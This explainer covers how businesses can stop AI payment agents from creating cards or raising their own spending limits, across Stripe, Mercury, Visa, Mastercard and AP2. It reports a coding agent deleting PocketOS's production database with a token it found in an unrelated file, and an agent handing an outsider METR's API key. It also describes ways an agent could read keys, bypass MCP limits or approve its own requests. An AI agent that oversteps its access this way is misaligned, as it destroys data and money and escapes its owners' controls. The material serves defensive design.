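| Privacy.com's connector, as listed by Anthropic | 14 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No tool listed |
| Meow, API | 7 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With further permissions |
| Ramp, API or MCP | 2 December 2026 | Yes, within company policy | Not stated | Not stated | For the card it requested | Not stated |

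Among the cards here that an agent can pay with, only Mercury's agent card comes with a clear statement that the agent can't create another like it, raise its limit or unfreeze it. It passes the whole test only if the agent's token also can't send or transfer money or change ordinary cards. Privacy.com's connector and a Meow key with `cards:write` fail because of their card permissions alone, so any firm cap has to come from elsewhere, such as Meow's daily limit or a small balance that the agent can't refill.

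All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, and PYMNTS repeats Mercury's claims without testing them. A business can test them by using the exact credential its agent will use to try to raise the cap by a dollar, create a second card and read its number, unfreeze a frozen card, and send a small payment, all of which should fail.

The business should repeat the test from time to time, because the set of tools can change after it connects the agent. Anthropic warns that it can't verify that the tools in its directory will stay the same. Mercury requires customers to reauthorize an existing MCP connection before the agent can use a write tool that needs a new permission, which at least gives someone a chance to refuse.

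## How can the credentials that set limits be kept from the agent?

A business can easily let an agent raise its own limits by accident. The agent may find an issuing credential (a key, login or session that can create cards or change their limits) on the machine where it works. Or someone may give it a credential for another job without noticing that the credential also covers cards.

### How an agent gets an issuing credential

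Keys often sit in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Stripe's *API keys* recommends this for businesses that can't use a secrets vault, a service that stores keys and controls who can fetch them. But a program normally passes its variables to any program it starts, so an agent launched from a developer's command line can usually read them all. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, read every environment variable on the computer and leaked live passwords.

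According to Stripe, a developer who uses a key to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to Stripe's MCP server puts the key in an environment variable before starting the agent. An agent that can run commands could read the key and send requests directly to Stripe's API, bypassing the limited set of methods the MCP server offers. A business should therefore choose the key's permissions without relying on the MCP server to limit what the agent can do.

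Keys stored in files are just as exposed. Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* warns against storing keys even in a private code repository, because developers keep copies on their own machines and a compromised program could read them. A coding agent works inside such a copy, so it could also read any keys stored there.

An agent that controls a logged-in browser doesn't need a key, since it can do whatever the user can do in the dashboard. Stripe requires a verification code, sent by email or text message, to create a new secret key. That stops an agent with only the browser from creating one, but not an agent that can also read the user's email.

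A connector can give an agent too much access without its tool names making this clear. Stripe's MCP server uses a single tool, `stripe_api_write`, for many different changes to an account. If the user's software remembers permissions by tool name, approving one harmless change could also approve the others.

Finally, an agent may be able to edit the server code that decides authorizations. That code can't override Stripe's stored limits, but the agent could remove every check the business added to it. Worse, an agent that can change a program holding the issuing key can make that program print the key or raise the stored limits.

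### Two cases from 2026

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. During a routine task, the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane said his company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Railway hadn't warned him that the token could also delete volumes. He later confirmed the data had been recovered.

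Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, agrees that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's API accepted it. He adds that the dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed, and it quoted its own instructions against destructive commands. A model's explanation of its behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but the token's permissions are undisputed. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that rules in a prompt can't serve as enforceable controls.

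In the second case, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was running agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that an outsider asked an agent for the key it used to pay for AI models, then used the key for three weeks. METR (2026) traces the theft to a flaw in the researcher's app that silently turned off the login check.

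METR had received the credits free from the model's developer, so the $600,000 wasn't a direct loss. Antipov (2026), in *$600.000 улетели в трубу* ("$600,000 down the drain"), explains that the key had no spending limit and that METR's usual testing was heavy enough to hide the theft. A limit enforced by the model provider would have limited the damage whatever the attacker persuaded the agent to reveal. METR later made its keys expire sooner, narrowed their permissions and set up alerts for unusual usage.

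Neither case involved a payment card. A business that leaves an issuing key where an agent can access it takes the same risks, except that this key controls spending limits.

### Restricted keys

Every Stripe account starts with a secret key that gives full access to the account. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes keys with limited access, whose creator chooses None, Read or Write for each type of data. The default is None, and Write includes Read. If a request needs a permission that the key lacks, Stripe returns an error.

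These permissions are coarse for cards. In November 2026, Stripe's *API permissions reference* listed a single permission, `issuing_card_write`, for both creating and updating cards. An update can raise a spending limit, unfreeze a card or edit its notes. A business therefore can't make a key that can create cards but not change existing limits. It also can't make a key that can only edit notes, which matters if a merchant lock depends on those notes.

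Writing to cardholder records requires a separate permission, `issuing_cardholder_write`, which helps protect a limit shared by all of a cardholder's cards. If a cardholder has a limit of $2,000 a month, a key that can write cards but not cardholders could create 50 cards with limits of $10,000 each, and total spending on them would still be limited to $2,000 a month. But the key could also create a card for another cardholder, so the protection works only if every cardholder in the account has a limit.

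An agent that only shops needs none of these permissions:

| Permission | What it would let the agent do |
|---|---|
| `issuing_card_write` | Create cards, raise their limits and unfreeze them |
| `issuing_cardholder_write` | Create cardholders and raise limits shared by several cards |
| `top_up_write` | Add money to the account's balance |
| `outbound_payment_write`, `outbound_transfer_write`, `payout_write` | Move money without using a card |
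| `webhook_write` | Change or delete the web addresses where Stripe sends its notices |

The last permission could also affect authorizations if the agent can delete the address where Stripe asks the business to approve a charge. Whether a charge is approved would then depend on how Stripe handles unanswered requests.

Even a key that can only read cards carries some risk. If the account's API returns full card numbers, an agent with `issuing_card_read` could pay with another agent's card. Some keys can also create other keys. Stripe offers the permission to do this, `api_key_write`, to apps it has reviewed and approved, and an agent shouldn't have access to such an app's key.

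A business can find out which permissions an agent needs by running it in a sandbox, Stripe's test environment, and checking the key's request log. It can then remove any permission the agent didn't use. It should also remove the original secret key once nothing depends on it, because a restricted key gives no protection if the agent can find the unrestricted one.

### Keys tagged for agents

Someone creating a restricted key can tag it as belonging to an agent. The tag makes the key subject to approval rules, under which Stripe holds certain requests until a person reviews them, but it doesn't change the key's permissions. Stripe sets up default rules when a business creates its first tagged key.

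A key gets the tag only if the person creating it chooses agent access when Stripe asks what the key is for. A restricted key created for a server and later copied into an agent's settings has no tag, so rules aimed at agents don't apply to it.

Stripe announced in November 2026 that its MCP server would stop accepting secret keys and untagged restricted keys in December. It said requests with those keys would get a 401 error, the standard response to a failed login. By 26 November, Stripe's *Treasury for agents* described connecting only through a tagged key or OAuth, which lets a user log in and grant access without sharing a key. This fits the announcement but doesn't confirm that the change took effect. A business can check by trying to connect with an untagged key.

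Either way, the change applies only to the MCP server. On 3 December, Stripe still listed secret keys as having unrestricted access to all its APIs. An agent that finds a secret key can bypass the MCP server and call the API directly.

### Approval by a second person

When a request triggers an approval rule, Stripe pauses it and notifies a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action, and if nobody approves within 14 days, the request expires. A business can limit a rule to requests above a certain amount, to certain people or tagged keys, or to cases where there are too many requests in a given time. It can also block the action outright.

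These rules don't cover card limits. As of 3 December 2026, Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* listed these actions that a business could make subject to approval:

- adding, changing or deleting a bank account
- inviting an administrator
- creating a payment from a customer, a refund, a credit note or a change to a customer's balance
- creating or canceling a subscription
- creating, changing or deleting an approval rule
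- for tagged keys only, converting currency, sending a payment, transferring money or paying out a balance

Creating a card, creating a cardholder and changing a spending limit are all missing.

Suppose an agent has a tagged key with `issuing_card_write` and `outbound_payment_write`, and the default rules are active. A person has to approve even a 50-dollar bank transfer to a supplier, but the agent can raise its card's limit from 100 to 9,000 dollars with immediate effect. It can then spend 9,000 dollars by card without triggering a rule, because the payment goes through the card network and doesn't use the key. Stripe doesn't explain why the default rules leave out limit changes. The reason may be that most of the rules cover actions that move money, and raising a limit moves none until the next purchase.

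Stripe's approvals guide lists only six default rules, which cover refunds, canceled subscriptions, outbound payments, outbound transfers, payouts and currency conversions. None of them covers card limits. *API keys* is misleading on this point because it gives "account configuration changes" as an example of what the default rules cover, and a reader could take that to include card limits.

Key permissions can stop an agent that only spends from changing its own limits. Without `issuing_card_write` and `issuing_cardholder_write`, it can't use the key to create a card or change a limit, regardless of what the approval rules cover. An agent that needs new cards has to get them from something else that holds the key, because the permission to create a card also allows raising its limit.

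The approval rules also need protection. By default, only administrators can create or edit them, but a single administrator can delete the default rules or change their conditions and reviewers. A business with several administrators can require approval for rule changes, though Stripe doesn't by default. A business with only one user doesn't have this option because Stripe lets it save only rules that target tagged keys. Stripe records rule changes in the account's security history, so someone could discover them afterwards.

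Stripe doesn't let people approve their own requests, but it treats the agent's key as a separate party, so the owner of a one-person business can still approve the agent's requests. If the agent also controls the owner's logged-in browser, it may be able to make a request with the key and then approve it as the owner.

A business can also make a mistake because only one active rule can apply to each action. If it replaces the default refund rule with one that requires approval for any refund over 500 dollars, an agent could make any number of 400-dollar refunds without review. The new rule would catch this if it also had a condition on the number of requests.

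Reviewers also need information that didn't come from the agent. Stripe lets the requester attach a reason to a request, and an agent that has misunderstood an order can write a convincing one. A reviewer who reads only that reason has no independent way to check the request.

### Confirmation in the dashboard

An agent that connects through OAuth acts for the person who logged in, and that person has to confirm certain actions in the dashboard, whatever permissions their own software remembers. The approval rules for tagged keys cover a slightly different list of actions. In November 2026, Stripe's default rules required review before a tagged key could cancel a subscription, but its MCP documentation didn't mark that action as needing confirmation. A business that switches an agent from a key to OAuth should check again which actions need confirmation. It can also add approval rules, which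 Stripe says can require review of further actions.

The gap in the approval rules for cards also applies here. By default, Stripe requires approval for agent actions that result in live money movement, but raising a card's limit doesn't fit that description.

OAuth has an advantage over a key because a connection lasts at most 14 days before the user has to log in again, and an administrator can end it sooner. The user can also grant different permissions for the live account and for a sandbox. But the confirmation takes place in the dashboard, so a person should do it on a device or browser that the agent doesn't control.

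### Restricting where a key works

A business can attach an access policy to a Stripe key so the key works only from certain internet addresses. A looser policy can allow a whole country or network operator, which suits businesses whose servers change addresses. Stripe blocks requests from anywhere else and notifies the business.

Like Mercury's list of permitted addresses, this restriction stops a thief from using the credential from an address that isn't permitted, but it doesn't stop an agent on a permitted machine. If the policy permits a large cloud provider's addresses, it may not stop the thief either. One of Stripe's examples allows any Amazon Web Services address in the United States, and an attacker could rent a server there.

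An access policy is much more useful when the agent and the key are on different machines with different outgoing addresses. If the agent finds the key in an old file, it then can't use it from its own machine. This protection fails if the two machines share an outgoing address, as computers in the same office or cloud network often do.

According to the September 2026 version of Stripe's *API keys*, deleting a policy leaves every key that used it open to requests from any source until someone attaches another policy.

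If a key leaks, the business should replace it immediately. Stripe's dashboard can keep the old key working for up to seven days alongside the new one, which is convenient for routine changes but leaves a stolen key usable. Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys* warns that the new key may leak the same way, so the business has to fix the cause and then replace the key again. Stripe doesn't guarantee that it will detect every leaked key.

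### A separate service that issues cards

An agent that needs a new card for each purchase can request one from a small program that holds the issuing key. The program accepts only a narrow request, checks it, creates the card and returns only the card's details, so the agent never receives the key.

Take the manager from earlier who wanted a flight for under 400 dollars. The setup could work like this on Stripe:

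1. An administrator creates a cardholder for the agent's purchases, with a limit of 2,000 dollars a month.
2. The manager records the task in a list that the agent can read but not edit. The entry includes the budget, the allowed type of merchant and the deadline.
3. The agent finds a fare of 312 dollars and sends the service the task number, the airline and the price. The request has no field for the cardholder, the card's monthly limit or the number of payments, so the agent can't choose them.
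4. The service checks the request against the task. It reserves 312 dollars of the budget before it creates the card. Otherwise, ten requests sent at the same moment might each find the full 400 dollars available.
5. The service creates a card that can make one payment, with an all-time limit of 312 dollars. If the agent repeats the request because the reply got lost, the service returns the same card.
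6. The agent receives the card number, expiry date and security code, and buys the ticket.
7. The service cancels the card if the deadline passes. It returns unused money to the task's budget only when no charge on the card is still pending, so that the agent can't spend the same money twice.

If the fare rises to 318 dollars before the agent pays, Stripe will decline the charge and the agent will have to ask again. The service could allow an extra 5 percent, making the limit 327.60 dollars, but the agent could then spend the extra on something else the airline sells.

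Each part of the system needs different access:

| Part | What it holds | What it can do at Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A password for the card service and the details of its current card | Pay with that card |
| Card service | A restricted key with `issuing_card_write` that works only from the service's address | Create, change and cancel cards |
| Authorization server, if the business uses one | The secret for checking that messages come from Stripe | Approve or decline a charge within the stored limits |
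| Monitoring program | A restricted key with `issuing_authorization_read` and `issuing_transaction_read` | Read purchases |
| Administrator | A dashboard login that the agent can't reach | Set cardholder limits, create keys and change approval rules |

The monitoring program can't freeze a card itself because that would require `issuing_card_write`, but the card service can offer it a second function that can only freeze cards. A person should still handle unfreezing.

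The cardholder limit protects the business if the service fails. Someone who takes over the service could create cards with any limits, but they couldn't change the 2,000-dollar monthly total, because the service's key can't update cardholders. The easiest way to make sure every cardholder has such a limit is to keep the agent's cards in a separate Stripe account from employees' cards.

The service can't verify that the agent chose well. If a malicious page causes the agent to request a card for the wrong airline at 312 dollars, the request may pass every check. The service also depends on the task list, so an agent that can add tasks could create ten, each with a 400-dollar budget, and would be limited only by the 2,000-dollar total.

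The service must also refuse requests when one of its checks breaks. If it can't reach the task list, for example, it shouldn't issue a card. The METR app did the opposite, letting everyone in when its login check failed.

Some businesses could use a ready-made version instead. Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) introduced a wallet for agents in Link, the company's consumer payment service. According to eCommerceNews, Link issues a one-time card for each task, the user approves each payment, and the agent doesn't see the user's payment details. The user's approval replaces the check against the task list in the example above. Approving each payment works for an occasional restaurant deposit but would be tedious for a company making hundreds of purchases a day.

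### Who can change the service

Once the key is in a separate service, the risk comes from anyone who can change that service. If the company uses coding agents, one of them may well have access to the service's code repository. Without holding the key, it could add a function that raises limits or a line that writes the key to a log.

A business can reduce this risk by keeping the service in a separate repository and requiring a person to approve each change before it goes live. The approval has to come from an account that no agent can use. The system that installs new versions needs the same protection, because it can often read the service's secrets.

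Error messages can also reveal a key. Stripe's *Managed API keys* warns businesses that receive keys as environment variables not to expose debugging features or error messages that could show the keys. In this design, the agent reads every reply from the service, including errors, so the service should return only a short reason such as "over budget" and keep the details in a log that the agent can't open.

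## How do the card networks limit an agent's token?

Visa and Mastercard usually start from a card the user already has, whereas Stripe and Mercury limit an agent by giving it its own card. Under Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both introduced in 2025, the network issues an agentic token for the user's card and ties it to a particular agent. The user then tells the agent how much it may spend.

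The user's limit can be far below the card's. Suppose someone with a $10,000 credit line asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $150. If the shop charges $190, the issuer sees a charge well within the credit line. To enforce the $150 limit, some company must store it, compare it with the amount the shop requests and decline the charge. Both networks promise users control over what an agent spends, but the announcements and developer guides described here don't name the company that makes this comparison.

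### What tokens could already restrict

Mastercard (2025) presented Agent Pay as an extension of the tokens it already used for contactless phone payments, cards stored with online shops, and subscriptions. A network can tie such a token to one phone or shop. It can also require a cryptogram, a code that shows a payment request came from someone entitled to use the token. A thief who copies only the token's number can't produce this code.

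For agents, the networks also restrict tokens by the agent's identity. Visa gives each company that requests tokens an identifier, and agent companies register as the type `AI_AGENT` on its onboarding form. These restrictions limit who may use a token and where, but not how much they may spend. An agent whose token works at only one shoe shop could spend $90 or $900 on a pair there.

### A 150-dollar purchase through Visa

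Visa's developer guide covers registration and enrolment in detail. For the purchase itself, the fullest account is Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), from a payments company that Visa owns. One of its sample requests is for black running shoes with a purchase limit of $150, which would go through these steps:

1. The agent's company registers. Visa has to approve the company, and it uses the registration to check the agent's signature when the agent later asks for a payment credential. Some companies register through an intermediary, which holds one token identifier on behalf of many agents. No spending limit exists yet.
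2. The user enrolls a card. The company sends the card's details to Visa and gets back a reference to a token. The issuer can then approve the user's device, refuse it or ask for more proof, such as a code sent by text message or a confirmation in the bank's app. The issuer is judging the person and the device here, because there is no purchase to judge.
3. The user creates a passkey, a login key stored on the device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. If this fails, the company can't create a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved it to work without passkeys.
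4. The user asks for the shoes and confirms their identity. The company sends Cybersource a purchase instruction, which must include an expiry time, a description and an amount called `declineThreshold`, here 150 dollars. Cybersource returns an identifier for the instruction, so the limit now exists outside the agent's own software.
5. The user picks a pair of shoes and a card. The company asks for the payment credential and has to state the total, the currency and the merchant's name, country and web address. Listing the products is optional.
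6. The agent pays, and the authorization request goes through the network to the issuer.
7. The company reports the amount and the merchant to Cybersource, which returns a signed confirmation.

Visa could compare the price with the 150-dollar limit at step 5 or step 6. At step 5, the agent's company supplies the amount. An agent that overlooked the shipping cost could state 140 dollars for shoes that end up costing 190, and the request would pass. Only a check at step 6, which would use the amount the issuer is about to approve, would catch a charge that differs from what the agent declared.

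Cybersource doesn't explain whether either check takes place. The name `declineThreshold` and Visa's advertised "network-level controls" suggest that a purchase above the threshold is meant to be declined. But a business can't tell from the guides who would decline it, or whether a mismatch would lead only to a warning or a note for later disputes.

Cybersource has also changed its description of the product. An earlier version of Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* listed as a benefit that the product "verifies" that the agent is following the customer's purchase intent. The current list of benefits refers to "capturing" the intent in order to verify this. This may only be a wording change, because another passage in the current guide still says that Cybersource does the verifying.

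Visa's B2B Payment Controls service lets a company register its business cards and set controls on one card or many. Visa's guide to Intelligent Commerce doesn't mention that service, so a purchase instruction may not create the same kind of rule.

In Cybersource's workflow, the user chooses the product just before the agent pays and can object to a price above 150 dollars. That safeguard is absent if the agent buys while the user is asleep, and it doesn't help if the shop charges more than the agent displayed.

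### Can the agent raise the threshold?

Cybersource lets the agent update a purchase instruction, for example to change the spending limit. "Agent" here means the whole system that the registered company runs, including the code around the language model. How much of the instruction the model itself can change depends on how the company builds that system.

An update must include the new threshold and the method, time and result of the user's verification. Passkey data is optional. The guide has the user confirm their identity before the first instruction, but doesn't specify whether raising the limit requires a new confirmation. If no new confirmation is needed, a model that can send updates could raise the limit from 150 dollars to 1,500.

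As with an issuing key, a company can have a separate program send updates only after the user has confirmed the new amount. Enrolment needs similar care, because an agent that reads the user's email could enter a code the issuer sends there.

Canceling an instruction may also fail to stop a payment if the agent has already retrieved a credential. Cybersource doesn't explain whether canceling disables that credential, and one of its sample requests appears to ask for a payment code that stays valid for seven days (10,080 minutes).

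### Mastercard gives the limit to the merchant

Mastercard also registers and verifies agents before they can pay. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (2025), Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, explains how a shop can recognize a verified agent. The agent signs its web requests under a standard called Web Bot Auth, and the service that delivers the shop's web pages checks the signature. The agent then enters a one-off code, formatted like ordinary card details, into the shop's normal checkout form. The shop doesn't need to change its own software.

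Fourez says a merchant can receive "purchase intent data", which includes the user's spending limit, the contents of the basket and the period in which the agent may buy. The merchant can use this data to avoid or resolve a dispute. But Fourez describes it as part of a deeper integration between shop and agent, so a shop that only accepts the code in its checkout form may never learn that the user set a $150 limit.

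A merchant that receives the limit has some reason to respect it, since the user may later dispute a 190-dollar charge, but it also earns money from the sale. A fraudulent shop would ignore the limit, so a limit that only the merchant checks offers no protection when the user most needs it.

Mastercard may also apply limits itself. According to Fourez, agentic tokens "enable programmable transaction-level controls". Fourez and Haymond (2025), in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, promise that an agent acts "with the permissions and limits you define". Both statements are consistent with the network declining the 190-dollar charge, but neither specifies who applies the limit or what happens to a purchase above it.

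In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a format for signed mandates, which record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it mainly as evidence that merchants can use to decide whether to ask for more confirmation, and that everyone involved can consult in a dispute. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months".

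The draft specification goes further. According to the project's overview, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), limits on the amount, payee and merchant are "verified at execution time", and the network receives a signed record of the final payment. That could let the network compare the payment with the limits, but the overview doesn't state that it must do so or that it must decline a payment that fails. A shoe's color and size count only as information, so this check wouldn't stop an agent from buying the wrong pair for 149 dollars.

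Mastercard seems to regard enforcement as unfinished. In May 2026, it called "translating delegated intent into enforceable constraint" the decisive challenge for commerce by AI agents.

The table compares what the two networks' documents describe.

| Problem with the purchase | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Mastercard Agent Pay |
|---|---|---|
| The network hasn't registered the agent | Visa checks the agent's signature when it asks for a payment credential | The merchant can block the agent |
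| The user's device is new | The issuer can ask for proof or refuse | Mastercard mentions biometric checks on the device, but not the issuer's role |
| The price is above the user's limit for the agent | The purchase instruction contains the limit, but the guides don't name who compares it or what follows | The merchant can receive the limit, ask for confirmation and keep a record for disputes. The announcements don't describe a decline by the network |
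| The price is above the card's own limit | The issuer or its processor declines | The issuer or its processor declines |

### A firm limit underneath the token

A payment with a token still needs the issuer's approval, so the card's own limits apply. A business can enroll a virtual card with an all-time limit of 150 dollars instead of its main company card. The issuer processor will then decline a 190-dollar charge even if nobody compares it with the purchase instruction. Updating the instruction doesn't raise the card's limit, because changing the limit requires an issuing credential. A consumer could do much the same with a prepaid card that holds 150 dollars.

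Visa accepts credit, debit and prepaid cards for agents, but only those that its token service supports. Mastercard's launch announcement gives the example of a small textile company whose agent pays a foreign supplier with a token for a virtual corporate card. Neither network promises that every issuer's virtual cards will work, so a business needs to ask its issuer. This limit also has the weaknesses of any issuer limit, such as captures larger than the amount approved and stand-in processing, in which the network decides for an issuer that doesn't answer in time.

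An issuer could also set a lower limit for agents on an ordinary card if it can tell which charges come from an agent. Mastercard said at launch that issuers would be able to recognize these payments. A signal common to all networks is further off. In September 2026, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards and card tokens, listed ways to identify agents and mark their transactions only as possible future work (EMVCo, 2026). EMVCo's co-owners include American Express and Discover, according to City AM's *EMVCo Working on How Global Specifications Can Support Agentic Payments*.

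### Monthly budgets

A monthly budget is harder to enforce than a cap on one purchase, because someone has to keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows an agent 300 dollars a month for groceries. Say the agent spends 70, 80 and 90 dollars at three shops and then tries to spend 75 at a fourth. The token is valid and the fourth shop has done nothing wrong, but the purchase would bring the total to 315 dollars, which is over the budget.

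Verifiable Intent can express a budget, according to an independent proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). But a signed statement of the 300-dollar limit doesn't change as the agent spends, so after three purchases the fourth shop can't tell from it that only 60 dollars are left.

EMVCo's draft framework proposes shared "Intent Services", where participants in a payment could register what the user allowed, look it up before a purchase and update its status afterwards. EMVCo sees these services as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent, for cases where the permission lasts over several purchases. An issuer or merchant could use the service to check how much of the budget remains, but one of them would presumably still have to refuse any purchase that exceeds it. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September 2026, and PYMNTS points out that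 nobody has to adopt the framework.

An issuer's cumulative limit already tracks spending, but it includes everything bought with the card. If the user also buys train tickets with it, those purchases use up the grocery budget. A separate card with a limit of 300 dollars a month solves that, but the user then needs one card for each budget. If the agent could choose between a Visa card and a Mastercard, neither card's limit would match the budget, since neither issuer would see what the agent spent on the other card.

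### Where the schemes operate

Mastercard first offered Agent Pay in the United States through two issuers, Citi and US Bank, whose cardholders could use it by 30 September 2025, according to Fourez and Haymond. They expected all US Mastercard cardholders to have access by mid-November and the rest of the world to follow shortly afterwards. In the week of 30 September, OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT, the first place on its platform where Agent Pay could work.

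Mastercard and the Spanish bank Santander completed a live agent payment in Europe in March 2026, according to *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by ATXP, a company that sells payment tools for agents. That year, Mastercard was also working with partners in Australia and New Zealand on agents that order from approved suppliers and pay on a business's behalf.

Visa's documents give less detail about which cardholders can take part. In April 2026, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection for companies that want to accept or build agent payments, which includes spending controls. According to The Paypers, it was then in a pilot with partners including Amazon Web Services and the card-issuing company Highnote, and Visa expected to open it more widely during 2026. In November 2026, companies still needed Visa's approval to move from testing to live payments, according to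 its developer guide, which named no countries or issuers. Cybersource's guide still labeled its passkey service a pilot that might contain bugs.

These announcements count cardholders who could use an agent, which may be far more than the number who do. Mastercard reported in May 2026 that only one in ten people were willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own. The networks' rollout announcements also don't include how many agent purchases exceeded the user's limit, or how many of those were declined.

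## How do processors and payment protocols carry a spending mandate?

Visa and Mastercard let a user state a limit for an agent, but their documents don't make clear who enforces it. Processors and payment protocols pass limits along in two other ways. A processor can build the limit into the payment credential it gives the agent, as Stripe does with single-use cards and Shared Payment Tokens (SPTs). Or the user can sign a mandate, and other companies check the purchase against it, as in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

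### Link asks the user each time

Link's wallet for agents, which Stripe launched in April 2026, starts from the cards and bank accounts a person has already saved in Link. Stripe's product manager for the service, Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, describes how an agent uses it. For the 150-dollar running shoes from the previous section, the process would be:

1. The user logs in to Link and gives the agent access to the wallet.
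2. The agent finds a pair for 140 dollars and files a spend request, which includes an explanation of the purchase.
3. Link notifies the user, who approves or refuses the request on the web or in Link's phone app.
4. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card or an SPT.
5. The agent pays the shop, and the user can follow the spending in Link.

The agent receives a payment credential only after the user approves, and it never receives the user's own card number. Hill says the credential "can be scoped" by amount, currency and merchant, which leaves open whether Link always sets all three.

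At launch, the user had to review every request. Hill said Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and decide when an agent could pay without asking. On 30 November 2026, Stripe's guide for agents pointed consumers to Link but didn't indicate whether those limits were available. Users should check the app for the setting, since some purchases may no longer trigger a request.

Without approvals, spending limits would have to block the purchases that users can now refuse themselves. Today, if an agent stuck in a loop makes ten requests for 150 dollars each, the user gets ten notifications and can refuse nine of them. With only a limit of 150 dollars per purchase, all ten would go through, so the user would also need a cumulative limit.

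### What a Shared Payment Token restricts

An SPT lets a seller charge a buyer's payment method without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the payment method stays in "the agent's Stripe account", meaning the account of the company that runs the agent. That company creates an SPT for one seller, which submits it to Stripe to collect the money. In June 2026, the feature was still in private preview for sellers.

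The example in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a maximum of 10 dollars and expires 24 hours after its creation. These are the fields that restrict a token:

| Field | What it restricts | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `max_amount` | The most the seller can capture | Stripe |
| `currency` | The currency of that maximum | Presumably Stripe |
| `expires_at` | How long the seller can use the token to confirm a payment | Stripe |
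| `network_business_profile` | Which seller can use the token | Stripe, which grants the token to that seller's account |
| `external_id` (optional) | A particular shop on a platform, basket or other reference | Stripe's guide doesn't name anyone |

The company can also revoke a token at any time, after which the seller can't create a payment with it.

Two of these restrictions are tighter than their card equivalents. An SPT identifies the seller by its Stripe profile, whereas a card's merchant lock relies on messy merchant details. A card's limit applies to the amount the merchant asks the issuer to approve, but Stripe's developer reference defines an SPT's maximum as the amount the seller can *capture*. A shop that gets approval for 140 dollars therefore shouldn't be able to use a 150-dollar token to claim 190 afterwards. However, sellers can also use SPTs outside Stripe, and Stripe's guide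 doesn't explain who applies the maximum there.

Stripe also gives the seller risk scores, including the likelihood that the card is stolen or that the payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute. It recommends blocking or continuing the payment, but the seller decides.

A token's spending limit protects the buyer only if the seller charges the token. Lago, which makes billing software, uses an SPT only when the customer has no other payment method in Stripe. If the seller has the customer's ordinary card on file, Lago charges that card, and the token's 150-dollar maximum has no effect. Lago tells sellers who want to collect with the token to remove the saved payment methods. The buyer's agent may not be able to tell whether the seller has done so.

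### Who chooses the token's maximum

According to Stripe, the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total. This cap protects the buyer from a seller who charges more than the agreed price, but not from an agent that agreed to the wrong price.

Suppose the user's limit for the shoes is 150 dollars, but the agent misreads the instruction and picks a pair for 190. If the language model also fills in `max_amount`, it will enter 190, and Stripe will let the shop collect 190 because the token has no record of the user's 150-dollar limit.

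The command in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* uses the account's secret key. As with the card service described earlier, a company can keep that key in a separate program that compares the price with the user's limit before creating the token. With Link, the user sees the request before the token exists and can object to the 190 dollars.

A business can also create an SPT from a Stripe Issuing card. The token's maximum and the card's limits should both apply, because the purchase still has to pass the card's own checks. If the card has an all-time limit of 150 dollars, Stripe would decline the 190-dollar purchase even though the token allows it. The agent can't avoid the card's limit by creating a token with a higher maximum, unless it can also change the card.

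### AP2's two mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, so that no single company would control it, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

The names of the mandates have changed. PayPal, describing an earlier version, lists an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Version 0.2, which was still current in late August 2026, has only two. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines them as follows:

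- A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy. The merchant checks it.
- A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay for it. The companies that handle the payment check it.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions, such as "one pair of these shoes" or "no more than 200 dollars". A closed mandate authorizes one exact purchase, with a fixed basket and price. The user can approve closed mandates directly if they are present. If they will be away, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent signs the closed ones when it finds a purchase that meets the conditions.

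| Mandate | Who signs it | Who must verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user, in advance | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user, in advance | The credential provider and, where it takes part, the card network |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies. The merchant's payment processor must also make sure that the payment credential fits the checkout |

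The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and supplies a credential for each purchase.

To sign a mandate, software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the mandate's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the contents. The user signs on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that shows the mandate and asks for consent. Ordinary code must run this screen, because a language model could show the user one limit and submit another for signing.

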